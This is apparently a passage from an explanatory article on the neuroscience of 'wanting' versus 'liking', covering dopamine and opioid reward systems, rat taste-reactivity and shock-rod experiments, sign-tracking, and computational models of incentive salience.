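# Wanting and liking: why people pursue what they do not enjoy, and what pursuit reveals about their values

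## What do "wanting" and "liking" mean, and why were they thought to be one thing?

Neuroscientists who study reward distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure it gives. People mostly pursue what they enjoy, so the two usually rise and fall together. Into the 1980s, most researchers assumed that one brain process produced both. Experiments since then, at first on rats and food, indicate that "wanting" and liking depend on partly different brain systems and that either can change without the other. Researchers now apply the distinction to addiction, depression, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease.

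A small morphine experiment illustrates a gap between wanting and liking. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991), Lamb, Preston and colleagues let five people with histories of injecting heroin work for one injection each weekday. Each injection required 3,000 lever presses, with a brief light after every hundred. The contents of the syringe changed from week to week. The volunteers did not keep working for placebo, but four of the five kept working for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, the lowest dose offered. Yet their answers about that dose, including how much they liked it, did not differ from those about placebo. They reported clear liking only for the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

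The lights cannot explain the pressing, because the placebo weeks had the same lights. A faint pleasure that the questionnaires missed might explain it, but Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, the University of Michigan researchers who did most to develop the distinction between wanting and liking, favor another explanation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) treats the result as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. It says the same of an experiment by Marian Fischman, in which cocaine users pressed more for a very low dose of cocaine than for salt water while insisting that both were placebo. But *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) had cited Fischman's work as a case of a pleasure reaction below awareness. These cases therefore do not settle whether "wanting" or unconscious pleasure led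 people to press, but they do show that the amount of work people put in can be a poor guide to what they would say they got out of it.

This makes it harder to infer values from behavior. Three thousand presses a day looks like strong evidence that a person values the injection. Economists reason the same way when they infer preferences from purchases, as do companies when they infer satisfaction from hours of use. If the pull alone can make someone work for a thing, these inferences must also assume that the pull and the benefit go together in that case.

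### The terms

"Wanting" is short for incentive salience, Robinson and Berridge's name for the pull that a reward or its cue has on attention and action. A cue is anything that has come to signal the reward, such as the smell of a bakery. The pull often surges briefly when a cue appears or when a person vividly imagines the reward, and it can influence someone who isn't aware of any desire.

Cognitive wanting is desire in the everyday sense. It aims at a goal the person can state, and it rests on beliefs about what reaching the goal will bring. Someone who wants a bad tooth removed has a strong cognitive desire but probably feels no pull toward the dentist's chair. Cognitive wanting and this pull, called incentive salience, normally occur together, and according to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, incentive salience gives a cognitive desire its urgency.

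Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. Researchers can ask adults about this pleasure, but with newborns they have to watch the face. Newborns relax their muscles and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and even rats make similar movements.

Reward learning is the remaining component. It covers associations (this sound comes before food, this lever produces it) and explicit knowledge of the same facts. It is distinct from wanting because an animal can know which lever produces food and still not bother to press it.

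"Wanting" is in quotation marks because the ordinary verb implies a conscious desire, and incentive salience does not. Experimenters infer incentive salience from approach, attention and effort, both in rats, which cannot report desires, and in people who deny wanting the thing. Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks too, to mean the measurable reaction rather than the feeling.

Not everyone accepts that such reactions should be named after feelings. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that verbal report is the best evidence of one, and that science cannot determine whether a rat feels anything. Berridge answers that nobody can be certain of another human adult's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. That seems right as a defense of studying reactions in rats, but it does not show that any given reaction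 comes with a feeling, and much of the later dispute is about the link between the two.

### The brain systems and the tools

Neurons signal to one another by releasing chemicals, such as dopamine, that attach to receptors on the receiving cell. The ventral tegmental area, a cluster of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, sends fibers forward to the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens lies deep in the front half of the brain and links regions concerned with emotion to regions that control movement. This pathway and its related targets make up the mesolimbic dopamine system. A neighboring cluster, the substantia nigra, contains dopamine neurons that matter for movement, and their loss produces the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Both systems use dopamine, and this has caused decades of argument. If a drug that blocks dopamine everywhere stops a rat from pressing a lever for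 food, the food may have lost its value or the rat may have trouble moving.

Opioids are a separate family that includes morphine, heroin and substances the brain makes itself. Opioids acting at a few small brain sites, called hedonic hotspots, increase liking reactions. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimeter in a rat. The opioid and dopamine systems interact, though. Roy Wise points out in *Dopamine and Reward* (2008) that morphine in the ventral tegmental area frees dopamine neurons from inhibition, so a dose of morphine affects both systems.

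Researchers change these systems with drugs and lesions. An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor as the natural chemical would. An antagonist occupies the receptor without activating it, which blocks the natural chemical. Neuroleptics, the drugs psychiatrists prescribe for schizophrenia, are largely dopamine antagonists. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. A lesion destroys tissue, and with the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine an experimenter can kill dopamine neurons and spare most of the neurons around them. If an ability survives the loss of dopamine, dopamine was not necessary for it. Researchers can also raise dopamine and see whether the ability grows, which would show that dopamine can drive it. Dose matters because rats on a moderate dose of an antagonist can still run and climb, while rats with almost no dopamine left hardly move or eat.

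### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The idea of a pleasure system in the brain goes back to an accident in Montreal. James Olds, a psychologist with almost no surgical experience, was learning to implant electrodes in rats from Peter Milner, a graduate student. According to Norgren's *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015), they were aiming for the midbrain, but the electrode in Olds's first rat ended up much too far forward. Olds put the rat on a table top and switched on the current now and then. The rat kept going back to the spot where the current had last come on, and when Olds picked a different spot, the rat's preference moved with it. Milner then built a box with a lever so that rats could deliver the current themselves, and he and Olds published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner,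 1954).

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal that could deliver current to their brains. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour just by moving around the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. It was often around 5,000 with electrodes toward the back of the hypothalamus, and reached 7,000 at one midbrain site. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

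Olds worried that this might be a mere compulsion that occurs in a rat in a small box, so he made rats run a maze for the current. On the first run of each day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 50, then 30, then 12. They had not yet received any stimulation that day, so they were heading for something they remembered.

These measures (presses, running speed and tolerance of pain) all record work, not pleasure. Researchers came to equate the two through the vocabulary of the time. Norgren writes that reinforcement was then synonymous with reward, "and reward meant pleasure". Two years after the discovery, Olds described it in *Scientific American* under the title *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956), although the summary line beneath the title refers to drives and motivation.

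The theory Olds was arguing against also encouraged readers to explain reward as pleasure. That theory, then dominant, held that reward is only the reduction of an unpleasant drive such as hunger. But rats worked for electrical stimulation of the brain, which adds excitation and relieves no need. Olds presented this as support for the old hedonistic view that pleasure pulls behavior forward while pain pushes it. Once relief was ruled out, pleasure seemed the only explanation left, and hardly anyone considered that something could attract an animal without giving it much pleasure.

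As Wise recalls, early human studies confirmed that patients would work for electrical brain stimulation and found it pleasurable. But the psychiatrist Robert Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), which describes two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

### How dopamine became the pleasure chemical

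Electrodes show where stimulation is rewarding, but not which chemical is responsible. Researchers first suspected noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of dopamine, because drugs that interfered with it also reduced self-stimulation. Experiments discredited this explanation during the 1970s. One experimenter found that rats stopped pressing when a drug cut off their supply of noradrenaline, but only because they had fallen asleep. Once awake, they pressed again. Wise and Dale Corbett mapped the rewarding sites with a movable electrode, in steps as small as an eighth of a millimeter. The boundaries matched the dopamine cell groups, not the noradrenaline ones.

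Wise based his own hypothesis on experiments with rats given pimozide, a dopamine antagonist. In 1978 his group trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them on the drug four times, with normal training days in between. In the first test the rats pressed about as much as ever, roughly 200 times. In each later test they began normally but gave up sooner. Another group got no drug, and no food on the test days. They pressed 200 times in the first test, then 100, 50 and 25. Giving rats pimozide therefore had much the same effect as withholding their food.

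Wise's group also tested whether pimozide was building up in the body and slowing the rats down. They gave some rats the same series of injections in their home cages and let them press for food only after the fourth. These rats pressed avidly, so the decline in the others depended on having eaten the food while on the drug, and something about that experience had put them off. George Fouriezos said pimozide took "the jolts out of the volts" in the brain-stimulation experiments he worked on with Wise.

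Later experiments by other researchers supported this conclusion. Rats given haloperidol, another dopamine antagonist, ran down an alley for food at normal speed that day. They ran slowly the next day, when the drug had worn off but they still remembered the meal. This is good evidence that blocking dopamine changes something when a reward arrives, and it is hard to explain as a movement defect. It is weaker evidence that the drug reduces pleasure, because a rat would behave the same way if the food tasted as good as ever but had failed to strengthen the habit of running for it.

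Wise called the idea the anhedonia hypothesis, after the psychiatric term for an inability to feel pleasure, and he stated it in stronger and weaker forms. In 1980, in a passage that Berridge quotes, he wrote that dopamine synapses turn sensory input into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". In his more careful formal statement of 1982, he wrote that the drugs cause "a selective attenuation of motivational arousal", and he treated pleasure only as something that normally accompanies this arousal. Looking back in 2008, Wise stressed the careful version and said that it implied only a partial correlation with pleasure. That reading fits the 1982 wording but not the 1980 wording. The strong version was always likely to be the one that spread, because the hypothesis had "anhedonia" in its name.

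Two thirds of the commentaries published with the 1982 paper disputed its theory or offered an alternative. Most of the alternatives involved some kind of motor impairment. The strong form of the theory still spread. Robinson and Berridge describe it as the dominant theory of the 1980s and say that they believed it themselves. Berridge recalls thinking of liking and "wanting" as "two semantic sides of the same psychological coin".

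If dopamine turns the taste of sugar into pleasure, as the strong form of the hypothesis holds, then blocking dopamine should abolish or at least dull the pleasure, and raising dopamine should make sugar taste better. Counting lever presses cannot test this, since a rat that presses less may enjoy the food less or may just be less drawn to the lever. Berridge instead measured pleasure by rats' facial reactions to taste, which do not require them to work for food. He expected to prove Wise right, but rats with almost no dopamine left reacted to sugar just as they had before.

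## What shows that animals can want without liking, and like without wanting?

Berridge measures liking with the taste reactivity test. A rat that had to fetch its food would taste only what it wanted, so the experimenter puts the food directly into the rat's mouth.

### Scoring a rat's face

The test dates to the early 1970s, when Jacob Steiner described how infants' faces react to tastes (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*). Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted it for rats. An experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's cheek, then runs a solution through it and films the mouth.

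Berridge and Robinson's *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) details how experimenters scored a rat's reactions to a liquid. The rat received one milliliter over a minute, in a chamber with a transparent floor and a mirror underneath. The experimenters then reviewed the film in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. They counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking reactions. Gapes, chin rubs, face washing, flailing forelimbs and treading paws counted as aversive. Plain mouth movements and letting the liquid dribble out counted as neutral. Some movements come in long runs, so the experimenters scored those in blocks of two or five seconds to keep them from outweighing the rarer ones.

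The comparison with newborns is meant to justify calling a tongue protrusion "liking". Adults can hide their dislike of a bad meal, and children learn to, but newborns react differently to sweet and bitter on the day of birth, before they have learned to control their expressions.

The same conditions change both rats' reactions to tastes and people's ratings of them. Berridge and Robinson rely more on this than on the resemblance between rats and newborns, which would be weak evidence by itself. Hunger makes sweetness more pleasant to people and increases rats' liking reactions to sugar. A shortage of sodium does the same for salt in both species. People who fall ill after eating something often find it disgusting later, and rats gape at a sweet taste that preceded nausea.

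### Are the faces only reflexes?

Rats still make these faces after surgery disconnects the brainstem from the forebrain, and anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain, make them too. Berridge and Robinson accept that these rats and infants almost certainly don't experience pleasure. The brainstem can evidently produce the movements by itself. If no other part of the brain influenced them, the faces would be about as good a measure of pleasure as a knee jerk.

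But in an intact rat, the same taste can produce opposite facial reactions. Rats normally gape at a very salty solution, and after losing sodium they react to it as they do to sugar. A reflex tied to the taste itself would not reverse like this. When the brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain, hunger no longer changes rats' reactions, and they can't learn to gape at a sweet taste that made them ill. So in a normal rat, the forebrain strongly influences which reaction appears.

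Nader and colleagues proposed a subtler version of the objection, that the rat's state changes how food tastes and its facial expression changes as a result. Sugar might taste bitter to a rat that once got sick after eating it. However, people who have developed an aversion to a sweet food say that it tastes as sweet as before but has become unpleasant, and hungry people rate sugar as more pleasant but not sweeter. Salt provides weaker evidence for Berridge and Robinson, since a lack of sodium does seem to change how intense salt tastes.

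Wise also suggested that the test only records whether the rat is going to swallow or reject the liquid. The best evidence against this comes from rats with damage to the central amygdala, part of a cluster of nuclei involved in both fear and appetite. When these rats lack sodium, they don't drink salty water from a spout or swallow more of it when it runs into their mouths. Their facial expressions still change from disgust to liking, as any sodium-starved rat's would. The lesions may have cut fibers passing through the amygdala rather than damaged the amygdala itself, but either way the rats like the salt without seeking it.

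So the faces are more than reflexes, but Berridge and Robinson say that the test does not measure the subjective experience of pleasure. It measures how the brain evaluates a taste, which could in principle happen without any feeling. LeDoux's doubt about what rats feel therefore applies to every result below, but the results can still refute a claim about which chemical produces the evaluation.

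### Rats without dopamine

Berridge, Venier and Robinson first reported normal reactions to sugar after dopamine lesions in 1989. Those lesions had destroyed only 85% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region next to the nucleus accumbens that also receives dopamine fibers, and the researchers had not measured dopamine in the accumbens. The surviving dopamine may have been enough for pleasure.

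Berridge and Robinson therefore aimed for a more complete loss of dopamine. They injected the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into 28 rats, where the fibers from both midbrain dopamine clusters run close together, and gave ten control rats the same operation without the toxin. Most of the lesioned rats stopped eating and drinking. They could still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignored food under their noses, and the experimenters had to feed them through a stomach tube. Of the lesioned rats, the analysis included only the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily for 17 days after surgery.

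These 12 animals had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the accumbens. The often-quoted figure of 98 to 99% applies to the worst affected. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three of those eight had lost about 99% or more in both regions.

The lesioned rats still made about as many liking reactions to sugar as the controls, and both groups made more to strong sugar than to weak. The eight rats with the greatest neostriatal loss made more than the controls, 5.9 on average against 3.3, although the difference disappeared in the three most depleted rats. All the lesioned groups reacted to bitter quinine as the controls did.

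Jane Stewart had suggested that dopamine might still matter for pleasure. Losing it might disconnect the face from the forebrain, so a rat that no longer enjoyed anything would still make normal-looking faces. Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving the rats a new sweet drink and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After three pairings, the lesioned rats reacted to the drink with disgust, just as the controls did. A brainstem disconnected from the forebrain cannot learn this reaction. In a further experiment, the sedative diazepam, which makes food more palatable to rats, increased liking reactions in both groups. Learning could therefore still reduce liking in the dopamine-depleted rats, and a drug could increase it.

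One of the three most depleted rats kept making liking reactions to the drink that had sickened it, while also showing new signs of disgust. The groups were small, and with 12 rats a slight loss of liking could have gone unnoticed. But the strong form of Wise's hypothesis predicts a large loss, and in the first experiment the depleted rats showed, if anything, more liking than the other rats.

Lesions can show only that liking survives without nearly all of this dopamine. Dopamine might still take part in liking in a healthy brain, as Berridge and Robinson acknowledge. Some recordings fit such a role. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025), sugar in a rat's mouth produced a weaker dopamine response once the rat had learned an aversion to it. Dopamine seems to track how good the taste is, which is compatible with the lesion results because a signal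 can track an evaluation without producing it.

*Dopamine in the Brain* (2015) also reviews another laboratory's experiments on mice engineered to lack dopamine. Some of these mice received caffeine, which got them moving, and then explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On a later day, after a drug had restored their dopamine, they showed that they had learned where the food was. The experimenters concluded that the mice needed dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

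### A disagreement about licking

Drugs that block dopamine also leave rats' facial reactions to tastes unchanged. Parker and colleagues reported that the dopamine antagonist pimozide gradually reduced liking when a taste lasted for more than a few minutes, but a later collaborative re-examination did not reproduce the crucial evidence.

Studies of licking give a different result. Rats lick sugar water in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar is diluted, so many researchers use burst length as a measure of palatability. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) notes that the dopamine blocker raclopride also shortens the bursts, so on this measure blocking dopamine looks much like making the water less sweet.

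Castro and colleagues respond that licking is voluntary. The rat has to keep returning its tongue to the spout, so a short burst may mean less "wanting" rather than less liking. An experiment by Tyrka and Smith supports this. Rat pups on dopamine blockers swallowed as much sugar solution as usual when it ran into their mouths, but drank less when they lay in the solution and had to lower their heads to lap it up. Because the sugar was the same and only lapping required the pups to go and get it, less "wanting" is the likelier explanation for short bursts, though burst length could still carry some information about pleasure.

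### Raising dopamine

If dopamine drives "wanting", then raising it should make animals pursue rewards more without changing their facial reactions to taste. The first test used an electrode to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, near the sites where Olds's rats had pressed the lever fastest. Stimulation there also makes rats eat, and Hoebel had proposed that it does so by making food taste better. Berridge and Valenstein tested this in 1991 by running sugar into rats' mouths with the current on and off. According to Castro and colleagues, stimulation made the rats eat more than four times as much but did not increase their liking reactions. If anything, the rats showed more disgust.

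In this case, an animal eats a food that it seems to like no better, and perhaps less. We can infer less about dopamine in particular, because the current excites whatever lies near the electrode, not just dopamine fibers.

Altering genes is a more selective method. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with only a tenth of the usual dopamine transporter, the protein that clears released dopamine, so they had 70% more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. The mutants ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and headed more directly for the reward. When researchers put sugar directly into their mouths, the mutants made no more liking reactions than ordinary mice.

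The mutants also needed fewer trials to learn the runway, so perhaps they ran better only because they had learned better. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) describes a test of this explanation, in which experimenters triggered the loss of the transporter in adult mice only after they had finished training. The extra dopamine still made the mice perform more for rewards, so it can increase pursuit of a reward an animal has already learned about.

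### Where opioids increase liking

Experimenters look for hedonic hotspots by injecting a tiny amount of an opioid into one spot in a rat's brain, running sugar into the rat's mouth and counting its reactions. The opioid is most often DAMGO, which activates the mu receptor, one of the brain's main opioid receptors. The experimenters inject other rats in different spots and combine the results into a map.

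The map is useful only if the experimenter knows how far each injection reached. Active neurons produce a protein called Fos, and staining for it shows a plume of altered activity around the injection. Peciña and Berridge compared the plumes from injections that increased liking with those from injections that did not, to narrow down the region responsible. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* (2013) repeats their caution that the drug may not have acted directly on the stained neurons. Activity can change some distance from the receptors where the drug acted.

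Mapping of the nucleus accumbens revealed a hotspot in the upper front part of the medial shell, its inner edge. Opioid injections there roughly tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. But the same drug made rats eat two to eight times as much wherever in the medial shell it was injected. Over most of this area, then, an opioid makes rats eat far more without making them like the food more.

A second hotspot lies in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, a structure that receives signals from the accumbens. An opioid there increases both liking and eating, while damage or temporary inactivation replaces liking for sugar with disgust. Castro and colleagues knew of no other site in the brain where this replacement happens. In the front half, an opioid reduces both liking and eating. Bicuculline, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA, makes rats eat more when injected anywhere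 in the ventral pallidum, but it does not change their facial expressions.

*Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports a hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain. The opioid DAMGO raised liking there to 173% of the control level, and reduced it to 61% at a neighboring site. Anandamide, which the brain makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, can also increase liking. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (2018), injecting it into the accumbens hotspot increased liking by 28% on average. Adding an opioid blocker to the injection cancelled the effect, so anandamide seems to need the brain's own opioids to work.

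Janbandhu, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, argue that the dopamine and opioid systems differ in degree and are not strictly separate, although popular summaries often say that dopamine controls "wanting" and opioids control liking. They cite recordings in which opioid stimulation of the accumbens increased both liking reactions and the firing of neurons in response to reward cues, while dopamine stimulation increased only the firing.

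The evidence seems stronger for "wanting" without liking than for liking without "wanting". In several kinds of experiment, extra dopamine increases pursuit without changing liking. Opioids don't provide an equally good case of increased liking with unchanged pursuit, because injecting them into hotspots also increases eating. The evidence for liking without "wanting" comes from animals with impaired brain function, such as dopamine-depleted rats and rats with amygdala damage.

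Almost all the evidence on liking also concerns tastes, mostly sweet ones, and much of it comes from Berridge's laboratory and its collaborators. A test that requires putting liquid in a rat's mouth cannot measure how much the rat enjoys company, sex or cocaine. Dopamine might contribute to the pleasure of some of these even if it adds nothing to the pleasure of sugar. Asking people to rate their own pleasure is a better way to test this.

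### Rats that return to a shock rod

Another approach is to test whether brain stimulation can make animals pursue something that nobody would expect them to enjoy. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser shining through an implanted fiber could excite them. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that stuck out of the wall and gave a shock when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimeters of the rod. Control rats had the same fiber and laser but no light-sensitive protein.

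The control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept as far away as they could for the rest of the 20 minutes. Many kicked bedding toward it, which rats do to threatening objects. The stimulated rats kept going back, taking an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time, but returned within seconds or minutes and hovered over the rod, sniffing it. About two thirds nibbled or chewed it.

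The stimulated rats also worked to reach the rod. When the experimenters hid it behind a large block, all five stimulated rats in the test climbed over, on average about five times in 15 minutes. In a different chamber with no rod, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. They did this over three times as often as for a sound from their home cage. Their effort alone would suggest that they valued the rod.

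The attraction depended on the laser. With the laser off, the rats almost entirely stopped chewing the rod after the first shock, and seven out of eight touched it less than half as often. Some began kicking bedding at it. The rats had apparently learned that the rod hurt, but had still gone back to it while the laser was on.

Two findings count against the possibility that the stimulation numbed the pain, which the central amygdala helps regulate. The rats flinched, and in a separate experiment, laser stimulation during a tone that warned of an unavoidable foot shock made rats freeze more, when numb rats should have frozen less. Warlow and colleagues still allow that some of the rats that chewed longest may have had partly numb mouths.

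Another possibility is that the rats came for the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. In 2020 this looked unlikely, because only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the laser alone. But when Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Wanting what hurts*, about 60% of their rats did so. The shock-rod effect was also larger, with around 14 shocks a day compared with fewer than two for controls.

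The study's best evidence against the idea that the rats accepted the shocks to get the laser comes from a dummy rod that looked much the same and triggered the laser but gave no shock. Rats seeking the laser should have preferred this rod, but they touched it no more often than the controls did, and no more often with the laser on than with it off. At the shock rod, no rat stopped just short of contact, which would have given it the laser without the shock. Rats that never worked for the laser alone took nearly as many shocks as those that did, but there were only 11 of them, split between two versions of the experiment, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The laser's own appeal probably contributed to the effect in some rats, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

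Nguyen and Berridge also found that exciting only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, was enough to produce the attraction, while exciting only those with D2 receptors, the other main type, was not. This result and the signs of increased activity in the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens fit the idea that the mesolimbic dopamine system is involved. But neither experiment blocked dopamine to see whether the attraction would disappear.

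Warlow and colleagues call their result perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" in the complete absence of liking. The "wanting" is hard to dispute, given the climbing and the work for the sound. The complete absence of liking is an inference from the shocks and flinches, because there is no equivalent of the taste test for a metal rod. An earlier study did find that the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their liking reactions to it.

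The rats may not have wanted to be shocked. Some briefly held a paw back, as if to avoid the shock, before curiosity brought them too close. Warlow and colleagues think that the rod itself had become attractive, as a lever that signals food can, and that the rats were shocked because they stayed near it. The experiments show that stimulating particular neurons with a laser can make an animal pursue something that repeatedly hurts it, but they don't show how often this happens without stimulation.

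## How does a cue make a reward wanted?

The rats kept going back to the shock rod under laser stimulation, but an ordinary metal lever can attract a rat in a similar way once it signals food. In the usual procedure, the lever slides out of the wall for several seconds, and a food pellet drops into a dish as the lever retracts. The rat gets the pellet whatever it does. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning because the rat learns that one event precedes another, as Pavlov's dogs did. In instrumental learning, the reward depends on what the animal does.

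Many rats run to the lever anyway. They sniff, nibble and bite it, and go to the dish only when the lever has retracted, a behavior called sign-tracking. Other rats go straight to the dish and wait there, which is called goal-tracking, and some alternate between the two. People differ in a similar way. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes a computer task in which some people look longer at a picture that predicts a coin, and others look longer at the place where the coin will appear.

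A cue can also make an animal work harder for the reward itself, an effect called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Suppose a rat learns that a sound precedes sugar pellets and, in separate sessions, that pressing a lever earns them. If the sound then plays while the rat is at the lever, the rat presses more. This can't be a habit of pressing at the sound, because the rat had never heard the sound while pressing. The sound also changes neither the sugar nor what the rat knows about getting it. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) distinguishes specific transfer, in which the animal works harder for the reward the cue predicts, from general transfer, in which it works harder for a different one, such as another food. In rats, this cue-driven seeking depends on mesolimbic dopamine projections, but retrieving the reward does not, according to *Mesolimbic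 dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019).

### Which kind of learning needs dopamine?

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food, but the lever is much more attractive to sign-trackers. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used this difference to test whether dopamine matters for the prediction or the attraction. They used two lines of rats bred over about 20 generations for high or low activity in unfamiliar surroundings. The high-activity line reliably sign-tracks and the low-activity line goal-tracks. Both lines learned their responses at the same rate. In a later test without food, rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear for two seconds. Both lines did so, but the lever was a stronger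 incentive for the sign-trackers.

The researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine at the lever grew and the burst at the food shrank. In goal-trackers, the burst at the food persisted and the burst at the lever did not reliably grow. Ordinary rats from a commercial breeder showed the same difference, although each group contained only five or six animals.

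Flagel's group then gave other rats flupenthixol, a dopamine antagonist, before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of approach. In the eighth session, without the drug, the sign-trackers still did not track the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the dish as readily as goal-trackers that had never been given the drug, so they had been learning despite it.

Learning to goal-track seems to depend partly on dopamine, although Flagel and colleagues concluded that it does not require intact dopamine transmission. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019), blocking D2 dopamine receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking, but blocking D1 receptors impaired the learning of both responses. Sign-tracking still seems to depend more heavily on dopamine. *Modelling Individual Differences in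 the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) describes an experiment in which another group put flupenthixol directly into the accumbens core of trained rats. The drug reduced sign-tracking and left goal-tracking essentially unchanged.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The movement of dopamine from food to lever in sign-trackers matches a pattern that has shaped theories of learning since the 1990s. Dopamine neurons respond at first to an unexpected reward, and after training they respond to the cue that predicts it. On the leading interpretation they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this among the most influential ideas in neuroscience. Its usual form comes from a method called temporal-difference learning:

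δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error, and r is the reward at this step. V(now) is the total future reward the animal expects from its present situation, and V(next) is the total it expects from the next one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the animal adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and food worth 10 always follows it. Let γ be 0.9, and let each correction be a fifth of the error. The tone starts with a value of 0. When the first food arrives, the animal expects no further reward, so δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the tone's value rises to 2. The second food produces an error of 10 − 2 = 8, and the tone's value rises to 3.6. After many trials, the tone is worth 10 and the food produces no error. The error now comes at the tone. The animal expected nothing a moment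 earlier, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the food fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

The firing of dopamine neurons often tracks prediction errors. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) describes how these neurons fire more when a reward comes early. When it comes late, they fire less at the expected time and more when it arrives. This signal can also cause learning. When experimenters used light to excite rats' dopamine neurons just as a reward arrived, imitating a prediction error, the cue produced more reward-seeking long afterward.

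Goal-trackers fit the theory less well. Their dopamine response to the food did not shrink as they learned that the lever predicted it, even though the food should have surprised them less. Heck and colleagues describe a compromise in which sign-trackers learn mainly through dopamine prediction errors, while goal-trackers rely more on a system that learns which event follows which.

The prediction-error theory can also account for "wanting". McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that a cue's incentive salience is its learned value, V. If they are right, a cue can attract an animal only as much as past rewards justify, and its attraction can change only through further experience.

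### Adding the state of the body

Berridge builds on a different tradition. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational properties of its reward. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that how strongly the cue attracts someone depends on their body's state at the time. The smell of bread, for example, attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten.

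Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed this idea as an equation. In their model, the brain keeps the learned value as it is and adjusts it afresh at each encounter by a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the current bodily state:

incentive salience = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next)

In this equation, r is the learned value of the reward tied to the cue, and r̃ is that value adjusted by κ. κ is always positive. When it equals 1, the body is in the same state as during learning, and the equation gives the ordinary learned value. Appetite, or a drug that activates the dopamine system, raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

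The adjustment has two forms. The multiplicative form is κ × r, and the additive form is r + log κ. In the simulations that Zhang's group ran, a cue for a nasty taste settles at a learned value of about −1.3. With natural logarithms and no later reward to consider, the two forms give these results:

| κ | Multiplicative: κ × (−1.3) | Additive: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
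| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

The multiplicative form can't make a repulsive cue attractive, because a negative value multiplied by any positive κ stays negative. A stronger appetite would only make the cue more repulsive. In the additive form, the value becomes positive once κ exceeds about 3.7.

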